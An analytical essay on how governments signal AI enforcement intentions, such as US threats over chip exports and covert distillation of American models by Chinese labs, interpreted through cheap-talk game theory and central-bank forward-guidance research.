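# Credible signaling by governments about AI enforcement intentions

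## Who signals, to whom, and what a signal has to change

On 22 July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms steal intellectual property by covertly copying American AI models on an industrial scale. Six days earlier the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released its Kimi K3 model, and officials in Washington were accusing the company of such copying. What should a lab in Beijing have inferred from the post?

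The wording gave the lab little to go on. Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026) called the post a sharpened version of an earlier warning, but Bessent still named no company or date, and "on the table" meant only that officials would consider a penalty. According to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026), he had said the day before the post that "we have the ability to sanction them", but this remark described the government's power, not its intention. The lab had to judge the threat by other evidence, such as whether Bessent could carry it out alone and what had followed similar warnings. By mid-October, the government had listed no Chinese lab in response to the copying allegations, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

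An enforcement signal is any public statement or act from which others infer whether, when and how hard a government will enforce a rule. In June 2026, for example, the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for unlicensed shipments to the Chinese company Huawei, and a US Commerce Department official said the settlement "should serve as a warning to embrace compliance". The remark, published in the *News and Updates* of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, was plainly meant for other exporters. Since 2025 governments have sent such signals about the export of advanced AI chips, the copying of AI models, and model safety.

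### Speakers, listeners and tools

In the United States alone, several government bodies can act on AI, and a listener has to know what powers each one has.

| Speaker | Tools | Main listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls | Export rules, licences, the Entity List, civil fines | Chip makers, data centre operators, foreign buyers |
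| US Treasury | Sanctions that freeze property and forbid dealings | Chinese labs and the firms that do business with them |
| US Justice Department | Prosecution, seizure of illegal proceeds | Exporters and their employees |
| White House | Instructions to departments, decisions on when to act | All of the others, and foreign governments |
| US Congress | Statutes, mandatory reports | The agencies as much as the companies |
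| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Requests for information and, through the Commission, fines under the EU's AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models |
| State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the American states | Lawsuits under state law | Frontier labs (developers of the most advanced models) |
| China's Ministry of Commerce | China's own export controls and countermeasures | Washington, Chinese firms, foreign chip sellers |

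These powers overlap. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence settled with BIS and the Justice Department at the same time. It paid BIS a $95 million penalty over exports to blacklisted Chinese organisations and agreed with the Justice Department to forfeit $45 million.

The official who speaks may also not be the one who decides. A committee decides who goes on the Entity List, and BIS says its members are Commerce (the chair), Defense, Energy, State and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Bessent therefore directly controlled one of the two penalties in the post, but had at most one of five seats on the committee that decides the other. A careful reader in Beijing might have discounted the threat of listing for that reason. But a department can have more influence than its formal role suggests. BIS described its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips as written by and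 at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Companies that receive a government's signals differ in what they stand to lose. A chip maker has offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States, so a fine reaches it directly. A Chinese lab has few of these, and Washington can mostly take away its chips, rented computing and customers. Data centre operators stand between the two. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud companies already meter each customer's use for billing and can, in principle, cut a customer off in real time, so a government that credibly threatens the operator can reach a lab outside its jurisdiction.

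Foreign governments also hear these signals and respond. Five days after Bessent's post, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce dismissed the accusations as lacking evidence and legal basis in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), and promised "all measures necessary" against any action that did China substantial harm. The ministry also pointed to an audience Bessent may not have had in mind, nearly 200 American startups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models.

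### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student picks up much of the teacher's behaviour without the same training, and if it is smaller it costs less to run. Labs routinely do this with their own models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defending "legitimate AI distillation" while condemning the "large-scale, covert" kind. The disputed practice is distillation done at scale, in secret, and against the terms on which the teacher's owner sells access.

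In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models, and described how they gained access through shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxy resellers. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce denies the charge and says many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Acceptable and unacceptable distillation use the same technique, so governments have to tell them apart by conduct, such as the use of false accounts, the volume of use, or breach of contract. A government must make this judgment case by case, and a company reading a threat must guess where the government will draw the line.

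### Export licences and the Entity List

Under American export controls, an exporter who wants to send a controlled item to a restricted country must first apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a policy it announces in advance. The exporter should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore change what sellers expect without changing which goods need a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip though not the company's best, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The licences require an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers, and they limit total shipments to China to half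 of what American users receive. Tang and Tran doubt that Washington can check much of this once the chips are in China.

The Entity List instead restricts exports by customer. It names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled US goods without a licence from BIS, and it had more than 3,400 names in September 2025 by Kharon's count. Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications, generally with a presumption of denial. Under the regulation that BIS applies, the government can list an organisation without proving a crime. It needs only a reasonable belief that the organisation is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Commerce Department listed the Singapore company Megaspeed on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department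 trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), reportedly because it feared the company was diverting AI chips (Pereira, 2026, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*).

Sanctions go further than a listing, which stops supplies but does not freeze assets. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block a foreign company's property and forbid dealings with it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that listing a Chinese AI lab would burden American cloud providers with customer screening, while blocking sanctions would also affect payments and hosting. Blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms whose products run on the lab's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

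### How far each kind of signal binds

Signals also differ in what a government must do to back out of them. A statute is the hardest to escape because only the legislature can repeal it, but its strength as a signal depends on whether it requires enforcement or only permits it. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would require the executive branch to identify firms that extract capabilities from American models and to vote on adding them to the Entity List. For sanctions, the bill uses only the word "may", which leaves the decision to the president. Just Security defends this choice because a president who can defer a penalty, or trade it away, has something to bargain with. The drawback is that a lab reading such a statute learns which penalties it could face but not much about whether the government will impose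 them.

A published rule binds companies from the day it takes effect, and it binds the agency until the agency publishes another. An agency can tighten or loosen its rules quickly by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is opened to public comment afterwards. BIS used this form for remote access in November 2026.

An agency can signal what it intends to pursue by issuing official guidance on how it interprets a rule already in force. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a licence requirement from November 2023 still covered the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to an analysis on the legal-news site Mondaq, it did so because of confusion that BIS itself had caused. A year earlier, it had announced that it would not enforce the new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide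 limits on chip exports from the last days of the Biden administration, and companies were unsure which requirements still applied.

Drafts and leaks bind nobody, but they can be very informative. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding the AI lab DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. The better inference for a lab was probably that the White House, not a lack of evidence, was the obstacle, rather than that its own listing could come any day.

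A speech or a social media post takes a minute to send and is about as easy to abandon. It can lead people to expect looser restrictions as easily as tighter ones. In November 2026 Bessent told an interviewer that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", which PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported as a statement that no more were needed. A formal document does not always add much either. In an April 2026 White House memorandum on distillation, signed by Kratsios, the administration said it would "explore a range of measures" against those responsible.

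Private letters do not fit this order, since some are strongly binding but almost nobody sees them. BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that particular items, including ones that previously had no controls, now need a licence. Export Compliance Daily (2023) noted that the bureau had sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before the October rule that restricted many chip exports to China. Strictly speaking, the letter becomes an enforcement signal only when its recipient discloses it and competitors can then guess what rule is coming. Other private messages commit the sender to nothing, such as the formal one the State Department reportedly sent Beijing in April 2026 about distillation by the AI labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

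### The deterrence condition

Whatever its form, a signal reaches a company's decision through the same small calculation. Suppose that breaking a rule would gain the company G, that the penalty would cost it F, and that it puts the probability of suffering the penalty at p. A company that weighs gains and losses in proportion holds back when

p × F > G

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime by comparing an offender's gain with the expected punishment. Suppose a company would gain $10 million (G) by breaking a rule and lose $40 million (F) if penalised. It complies only if it thinks the probability of a penalty (p) exceeds 10/40, or 0.25. If it puts p at 0.2, its expected loss is $8 million and it breaks the rule. At 0.3, its expected loss is $12 million and it complies.

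These figures are close to those in a real export case. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay BIS about $252 million for illegally shipping some $126 million of goods to a listed Chinese company. The penalty was twice the value of the transaction, the most the statute allows. Under that maximum, a seller who makes a profit of 10 on a sale of 20 faces F = 40. If the profit on the same sale were 14, the government would have to raise the probability to 0.35.

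For a Chinese lab, the penalty is harder to measure in dollars. According to people who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Distillation also largely saves a lab time, so the lab may weigh the penalty against the gain in months.

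So a statement matters only if it changes p, F or the date on which the company expects the penalty. The probability p is the chance that the government discovers a violation multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If the company puts these at 0.5 and 0.4, p is 0.2. A threat convincing enough to raise the second to 0.6 brings p to 0.3, and the company complies. But if the company thinks the government would discover only one violation in five, no such threat will be enough, because p would be only 0.2 even if punishment were certain after discovery.

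A higher penalty can deter even if the probability of punishment stays the same. With F = 60, the required probability falls to about 0.17. Delay raises the required probability. Applied Materials made its shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026. For a company that discounts future losses by a tenth a year, a penalty of 40 that is four years off is equivalent to about 26 today, so p must exceed 0.38. The date a rule takes effect also matters, because until then a buyer can legally do what the rule will forbid.

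The condition assumes that a company that complies escapes the penalty. Suppose the lab puts its chance of being sanctioned at 0.3 if it distils and at 0.1 if it does not, because it thinks Washington wants to hold Chinese firms back anyway. Not distilling then reduces its expected penalty by only 0.2 × 40 = 8, less than the 10 it gives up, so a threat that looked sufficient fails. China's commerce ministry encouraged that belief when it called the accusations an excuse to suppress Chinese companies. Just Security suggests that Washington could counter it by declining to escalate if the labs stopped and gave commitments that outsiders could verify. Bessent's post made the penalty depend on conduct but did not explain how a lab could show that it had stopped.

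## When words alone carry information: the theory of cheap talk

Bessent's post cost nothing to send and did not commit the Treasury to anything. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, in contrast to a costly signal, which the Georgetown research centre CSET defines as one whose sender loses something by backing down. A lab might reasonably ignore cheap talk, because a government with no intention of enforcing a rule could publish the same words as one that was about to enforce it.

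Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that words alone can carry information, because listeners act on them and a listener's mistake can hurt the speaker too. In their example, a job applicant, Sally, knows her own ability but the employer does not. The employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally is happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability and the employer learns nothing. Farrell and Rabin call a claim "self-signaling" when the speaker wants others to believe it only if it is true.

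Most enforcement threats lie somewhere between these cases. A government that intends to enforce a rule wants companies to know it. Even a government with no such intention would like them to worry a little, but it may not want them to worry so much that they cancel lawful sales and complain to Congress.

### The Crawford-Sobel model

Economists study this middle ground with the model from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, which is free and may be false, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both.

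In the enforcement case, the sender is a government and the receiver is an AI lab. The government knows its own resolve, t, which runs from 0 (it will never enforce the rule) to 1 (it will enforce the rule as hard as the law allows). The lab does not know t and at first considers every level equally likely. The lab's action, a, is how much it spends on compliance, measured on the same scale, so a lab that knew t was 0.5 would spend 0.5. The government would like the lab to spend t + b, where b is how strongly the government is tempted to sound tougher than it is. Both sides know b.

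In the version that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through for an MIT course, each side's loss is the square of the distance between what the lab spends and what that side would like it to spend:

lab's loss = (a − t)²

government's loss = (a − t − b)²

Suppose b is 0.1 and the government's resolve is 0.5, so it would like the lab to spend 0.6. If the lab believed exact figures, the government would announce a resolve of 0.6. The lab knows b, so it would subtract 0.1 from whatever it heard. The government would then announce 0.7, the lab would subtract 0.2, and so on until even weak governments claimed the maximum and the announcements carried no information.

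But this argument assumes that words must have a precise meaning or none. Suppose instead that the lab sorts everything the government says into two messages, "we may act" and "we will act". The dividing line between them can't be a resolve of 0.5. The lab would then spend 0.25 after hearing the weaker message and 0.75 after hearing the stronger one, the midpoints of the two ranges. A government with a resolve of 0.45 wants spending of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it would exaggerate.

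The dividing line that works is a resolve of 0.3, with the lab spending 0.15 after the weaker message and 0.65 after the stronger one. A government whose resolve is exactly 0.3 wants the lab to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it is indifferent between the messages. A government with a resolve of 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it sends the weaker message. One with a resolve of 0.5 wants 0.6 and sends the stronger message. Every government would like to exaggerate a little, but none gains by lying, because sending the stronger message with a resolve below 0.3 would move the lab's spending further from what the government wants.

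The same reasoning limits the number of messages. At any dividing point, the spending that the government wants lies b above that point, and it must also lie halfway between the lab's two responses. For both to be true, the range above the point has to be 4b longer than the range below it. With N messages the ranges therefore have lengths x, x + 4b, x + 8b and so on, and together they fill the scale from 0 to 1:

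N × x + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The shortest range, x, must be longer than zero, so N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

*Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017) derives the same limit in a slightly different form. Two messages are possible only when b is below 0.25, and three only when b is below about 0.083. The table gives the most informative outcome for several values of b. Its last column is the typical gap between the lab's spending and the government's true resolve (the square root of the average squared gap).

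| Temptation to exaggerate (b) | Most messages possible | Dividing points | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

When b is 0.25 or more, the government's statements carry no information, and the lab spends 0.5 whatever it hears. Economists call this babbling. When b is 0.1, a single, rather vague statement reduces the lab's typical error by more than a third. Anything that makes the lab better informed also helps the government, because the government's average loss equals the lab's average loss plus b².

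Babbling is always possible, even when b is small. If the lab ignores every statement, the government has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the lab is then right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language would start by treating statements as meaningless. In their account, listeners begin with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A lab that has seen a government fail to carry out past threats may have learned to discount new ones, but the model does not capture this because the government speaks only once in it.

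### Vague threats and exact reassurances

Because each range is longer than the one below it, a government can describe weak resolve more precisely than strong resolve. With b = 0.1, the message indicating weaker resolve places it within a range 0.3 wide, while the message indicating stronger resolve places it within a range 0.7 wide.

Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, found the same lopsidedness in bank regulation, an example close to AI enforcement. The regulator has a preferred level of risk for banks, and the banks would like to take slightly more. When the gap between them is 1/24 of the scale, the regulator can credibly announce three levels of tolerance. A lenient regulator can credibly say that its preferred level is in the top sixth of the scale, but a strict one can say only that its preferred level is in the lower half.

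Listeners tend to believe a government that signals leniency, because few suspect it of pretending to be softer than it is. Wolitzky notes that a sender who is always tempted to exaggerate can credibly "confess" to having the lowest type. BIS's 2025 announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule caused confusion about how far the reprieve reached, not about whether BIS meant it. A threat of the same length from BIS would probably have met more suspicion.

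All of this depends on the government having only a limited temptation to exaggerate its resolve. In the model, a government with little resolve wants only slightly more compliance than its resolve warrants. That assumption is reasonable if resolve reflects how much the government cares about the rule, and if excessive caution by companies also harms its interests. Chip exports arguably meet this condition. Washington moved Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026 because it was willing to see some sales to China, and it would not get them if sellers were too frightened to make any.

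Distillation is a worse fit. Washington would like Chinese labs to stop covert copying whether or not it is prepared to sanction anyone, so a lab has to assume that a bluffing government would make the same threats. As with Sally and the better-paid job, the theory implies that words alone give a lab almost no reason to raise its estimate of p, the probability of a penalty.

### Stein on the Federal Reserve

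The best-known early application of the model to a government is Stein's *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (1989). It argues that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could not simply announce its goals, since no announcement would be both precise and credible.

Conlon's *Can the government talk cheap?* summarises the mechanism. The Fed has a secret target, T, for the exchange rate and a publicly known target for interest rates. Its only tool is next period's money supply, which affects the two in conflicting ways, so the Fed will later compromise and move the exchange rate only halfway towards T. Today's exchange rate, however, depends on what traders expect. The Fed wants them to expect the rate to reach T, which they would do only if they thought its target was 2T. This is a case of time inconsistency, where the best policy to announce today is not the best one to carry out later.

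If traders believed exact figures, the Fed would always announce double its target, so traders do not believe exact figures. They can believe ranges, and one set that works is 0 to 1, 1 to 6 and 6 to 35. With ranges, in Stein's words, "if the Fed wants to lie, it has to tell big lies". A Fed whose target is 4 would like traders to believe 8. If it truthfully announces "between 1 and 6", they guess the midpoint, 3.5, which is 4.5 below 8. If it exaggerates with "between 6 and 35", they guess 20.5, which is 12.5 above 8. The Fed therefore does better by telling the truth.

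Conlon objects that nothing in the model prevents small lies. The same Fed could announce "between 5 and 11", and traders who believed this would guess 8, which is what the Fed wants. Traders would soon see through the lie, and the arrangement would break down. It survives only if an unfamiliar range always makes traders' beliefs jump in a way the Fed does not want, which Conlon considers implausible. Haubrich, who otherwise follows Stein, adds that a large and varied audience makes the problem worse, because many different reactions average out into a smooth response that the speaker can fine-tune.

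This objection has some force for AI enforcement, since analysts do notice small differences in wording. Trivium China treated Bessent's July post as a sharper version of an earlier warning, and if readers react to slightly stronger wording, officials have a reason to use it. Conlon accepts that cheap talk is more plausible when listeners face a few separate choices instead of a sliding scale. A chip seller deciding whether to ship a particular order faces that kind of choice, while a lab deciding how many accounts to use for distillation is choosing from a sliding scale.

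The working paper *When and how much to talk* goes further than Conlon. It finds that a central bank's imprecise announcements are meaningful only if the bank can be bound in some way, and that the resulting loss of flexibility can be very harmful.

The Fed's own record also fits poorly with Stein's model. The Fed has sometimes been exact, as in 2011, when it said that rates would stay low "at least through mid-2013". Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of Treasury markets from 1994 to 2025, which found that markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise. Traders would be unlikely to react this way if they dismissed precise statements as manipulation. One reason may be that they can compare the Fed's words with its decisions several times a year, which gives the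 Fed a record to protect that it lacks in Stein's model.

### Speakers and listeners in the laboratory

Nobody can observe a government's b, so economists have tested the model in experiments where they set b themselves. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) paired subjects at random. The sender saw a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and scored best by matching the true number. The sender scored best if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by b, which Cai and Wang set at 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. In theory, complete honesty is possible when b is 0.5, and only babbling is possible when b is 4.

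As the theory predicts, less information got through as interests diverged. But people told the truth more often, and believed more of what they heard, than it predicts. Even when interests diverged most, the true number averaged 3.25 when senders sent the message "5". If the message had carried no information, the average would have been 5. Most senders who said "5" were exaggerating, but by a moderate amount that a careful listener could correct for. Some senders always told the truth, some receivers always believed what they heard, and behavior did not clearly move towards the theoretical result over 31 rounds.

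A government's threat may have some effect even where the model predicts none, but I expect the effect to be smaller outside the laboratory.

Cai and Wang's subjects were paired at random and knew nothing about their partners' past behavior, whereas chip sellers and labs employ people to compare official statements with what happened afterward.

### One statement, two audiences

Governments usually speak to several audiences at once. A threat against Chinese labs, for example, reaches American cloud companies and startups as well as Beijing. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a second audience can make a statement either more or less believable.

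In a cheap talk model with two audiences, the speaker knows which of two claims is true, and each audience acts on what it believes. The speaker may gain or lose when an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite, depending on the audience and on which claim is true. An audience can trust what the speaker says in private only if the speaker gains from its believing the truth whichever claim is true. A public statement reaches both audiences, so they can trust it only if the speaker's gains and losses across the two add up to a net gain whichever claim is true.

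Suppose Washington has either decided to sanction Chinese labs or decided not to, and that its gains from the truth are as follows.

| Who learns the truth | Washington will sanction | Washington will not sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | +1 | −2 |
| American industry | +1 | +3 |
| Both, in public | +2 | +1 |

If Washington threatened Beijing with sanctions privately, it would gain 2 by bluffing even if it had decided against them, so Beijing would disregard the threat. A public bluff would also needlessly lead American cloud companies to drop customers and startups to abandon Chinese open-weight models. In this example, that harm of 3 outweighs the gain of 2, so Washington has no reason to bluff publicly and Beijing can believe the public threat. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

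If the harm at home were only 1, the public total in the right-hand column would be −1 and Washington would gain by bluffing. Neither audience could then believe its public statement, although Washington could still tell American companies the truth in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and expect a speaker in this position to confide in one audience and tell the other nothing. A lab in Beijing would then learn more from what officials told American companies in private than from anything they published, at least until officials began leaking to influence Beijing.

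By asking Washington not to cut off Chinese models, nearly 200 American startups therefore made sanctions politically harder and so less likely. They also made a clear threat of sanctions easier to believe, because a government that was bluffing would have alarmed them for nothing. But a threat gains this credibility only if it is definite enough to change what American companies do. A startup can read "on the table" and carry on as before, so a bluffing government risks little at home by using such a phrase.

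Opposite temptations to lie can also make an official honest. Before a summit, an official might want to seem tough to members of Congress and soft to Beijing, whatever the truth. Neither audience could believe what the official said in private, but in public the two temptations can cancel out, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. The official may still prefer to be vague. If Congress already assumes that sanctions are coming and Beijing assumes that they are not, a clear statement either way would disappoint one of them. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a manager who has two candidates for one promotion and keeps both from leaving by not revealing which of them will get it.

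### Undecided governments and uninformed officials

In every model so far, the speaker has a definite fact to reveal or hide, but often no such fact exists. Haubrich quotes Irvine Sprague, a former director of the agency that insures American bank deposits, on which banks the government considered too big to fail. Another regulator had hinted that the eleven largest were safe, while Sprague had named only the top two in a speech. Sprague said that "the right number is elusive". Banks that tried to work out the government's hidden number may have been looking for one that nobody had settled.

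A speaker may also not know about a decision that has been made or soon will be. In DeepSeek's case, an interagency panel had reportedly approved a listing that the administration was holding back. A panel member who honestly described the panel's decision would have misled the lab about what was coming. Suppose an official sincerely recommends sanctions, but the president accepts only four in ten such recommendations. If the government also discovers only half of all violations, p is too low to deter the company in the earlier $10 million example, even if the company believes everything the official says.

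Vague wording can also come from the speaker's uncertainty, not just from the temptation to exaggerate. Gati and Handlan (2025), in *Reputation for Confidence*, model a central bank that knows its forecasts are uncertain and considers how confident the public thinks it is. Such a bank is deliberately imprecise, and it speaks more precisely when it is more confident. They compared internal Fed documents with newspapers and found largely the same pattern, except that the Fed responded less to its reputation than the model implies. A lab that reads "on the table" cannot tell from the phrase whether the official is bluffing or is also waiting for the president to decide. Listeners may not allow for the speaker's uncertainty. When Cai and Wang gave their senders only unreliable information about the true number, the results hardly changed.

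If the government has not yet decided, its statement is better understood as talk about its future conduct. Central bankers divide such talk into forecasts (Delphic guidance) and promises (Odyssean guidance). Farrell and Rabin call a statement of intention "self-committing" if, once others believe it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. Someone who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to has a reason to go there, because the friend will be waiting. She also has no reason to lie about where she is going.

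Some enforcement statements come close to this. Suppose Washington and an ally would each restrict a chipmaking tool if the other did, but would lose sales by acting alone. If the ally believes Washington's announcement and acts on it, Washington has a reason to follow through. But Washington might want the ally to act first even when unsure of its own plans, and the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such a message is not credible for that reason. Farrell and Rabin take the argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

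A bare threat against a lab fails both of their tests. A government that doesn't intend to act would still want the lab to believe the threat. And if the lab believes it but distils anyway, the government faces the same decision as before, because acting would still put trade talks at risk and upset American companies.

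## What central banks learned from forward guidance

For two decades central banks have tried to influence what people do now by making public statements about future interest rates, a practice called forward guidance. Their record is useful for judging enforcement signals because investors trade on these statements, so economists can measure the effects.

### Why a central bank talks about the future

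A central bank normally steers the economy by setting the interest rate on very short loans between banks. Households and companies mostly borrow for longer, at rates that depend on where lenders expect the short rate to go. Suppose the one-year rate is zero today and lenders expect it to be 2% next year. A two-year loan then costs about 1% a year, the average of the two. If the central bank persuades lenders that next year's rate will be 0.5%, the loan costs about 0.25% a year, even though today's rate has not changed.

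Forward guidance matters most when the short-term interest rate is already at zero, where the Federal Reserve took it in December 2008. A central bank can't cut the rate much further, because people can hold cash instead. The Fed could still buy long-term bonds, and did, but investors took those purchases partly as another sign that rates would stay low. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chair at the time, later joked that monetary policy is "98% talk and 2% action" (Brookings, *What is forward guidance?*, 2023).

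A government that has caught nobody breaking a rule is in a similar position. It has no one to fine yet, so it can influence a lab only through what the lab expects.

### Forecasts and promises

A central bank's statement about future interest rates can be a forecast or a promise. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) called these Delphic and Odyssean guidance in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*. Delphic guidance is a forecast of the economy and of what the bank will probably do about it, named after the oracle at Delphi, who predicted the future but promised nothing. Odyssean guidance is a promise to do something later even if it is then unwelcome. It is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

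When interest rates are at zero, a central bank can stimulate the economy more by promising to keep them there than by forecasting that they will stay there. If it promises to keep rates at zero for longer than a recovering economy needs, people expect a stronger economy and higher inflation, and they spend more now. Once the recovery arrives, that extra spending has already happened, and the bank would rather raise rates to hold inflation down than keep its promise. Campbell and colleagues point out that a central bank has only its reputation to hold it to such a promise.

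Listeners often can't tell whether a central bank is making a promise or a forecast. In January 2012 the Fed said it expected exceptionally low rates until "late 2014". This was good news if the Fed was promising to keep rates low even if the economy picked up, but bad news if it was forecasting a slump long enough to require low rates for nearly three more years. Campbell and colleagues treated the question of which it meant as open, even though one of them, Charles Evans, attended the Fed's meetings as president of its Chicago bank.

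Bassetto (2019) argues in *Forward Guidance* that even a promise is cheap talk, because after each statement the Fed's committee kept meeting eight times a year and could have voted to raise rates at any meeting. Bassetto shows that if the public already knows everything the bank knows, announcements add nothing, because the bank could reach the same outcomes without them. They help when the bank has private information about its own preferences or beliefs. For instance, the bank might accept a theory that rates should stay at zero for a long time, while the public doubts that the bank accepts it.

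Forward guidance can be honest because the bank will make more announcements later and loses credibility if it misleads people. In Bassetto's account, then, guidance lets a bank use the credibility it already has but cannot replace commitment. Duarte (2019) adds that a bank can build that credibility over time, though he finds it unclear when guidance is better than general openness. In laboratory experiments, however, Duffy and Heinemann (2018) found that reputation was a poor substitute for commitment and that cheap talk brought only small or temporary gains.

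Bessent's "on the table" was Delphic at most. It revealed a little about the Treasury's thinking and promised nothing.

### Measuring what the words did

Economists measure the effect of a statement by comparing prices just before and just after it. They often use futures contracts on the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Fed controls. The price of a contract is 100 minus the average rate traders expect in a given month, so a price of 98 means an expected rate of 2%. If the price drops to 97.9 within minutes of an announcement, traders have raised their expected rate by 0.1 percentage points. The earlier price already reflected what traders expected, so the change measures only the surprise. The best-known work, by Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson, uses a 30-minute window, which leaves little time for other news to affect the price.

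Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005) found that two numbers summarised more than 90% of the movement in interest-rate futures around Fed announcements, one for the surprise about the current rate and one for the surprise about the path of later rates. The largest path surprise in their sample came on 28 January 2004, when the Fed left its rate unchanged but replaced its statement that it could keep policy loose "for a considerable period" with one that it could "be patient" before tightening.

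Campbell and colleagues extended the work to 2007 with daily prices. Between 1994 and 2007, a path surprise that raised the rate expected a year ahead by one percentage point increased the ten-year Treasury yield by 0.56 points and long-term corporate bond yields by about a third of a point. Surprises about the current rate had no detectable effect on corporate bond yields. News about the Fed's future conduct therefore affected companies' long-term borrowing costs more than its immediate decisions did.

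The method measures how much traders changed their minds but not why. *The Event-Study Activity Puzzle* (2017), which covers the Fed's meetings from 1994 to 2010, found that when markets raised the rate they expected a year ahead by one point, private forecasters raised their forecast of next quarter's annualised growth by 0.66 points and cut their unemployment forecast by 0.21 points. In textbook models, news of higher future rates should instead make forecasters more pessimistic about growth.

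Campbell and colleagues suspected that forecasters were treating the Fed's guidance as Delphic, meaning that when the Fed hinted at higher rates, they inferred that it had seen signs of a strong economy. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, using the Fed staff's own forecasts, which the Fed keeps secret for five years. They subtracted private forecasts from the staff's to estimate what the Fed knew and the public did not, then calculated how much of each rate surprise this gap could predict. The predictable part accounted for the whole puzzle. A one-point rise in it went with a 2.88-point rise in the growth forecast, while the rest of the surprise had almost no effect on forecasts.

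About 80% of the variation in the rate surprises remained unexplained, and promises might account for some of it. The 2016 follow-up used a model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened from 2009 to 2014 without Odyssean guidance. In the model, the economy would have done better in the first years after the crisis if the Fed had followed its old habits. From late 2011, after the Fed began naming dates, its promises appear to have raised output and moved inflation closer to target. This evidence is weaker than the work on forecasts because the model treats all guidance as Odyssean, so it can't test whether investors heard the guidance as a promise.

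A threat of enforcement could backfire, as the Fed's hints did. When American agencies announced in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had distilled American models, and described how, they meant it as a warning. But another lab could have learned from the announcement that the method works and that six competitors were using it.

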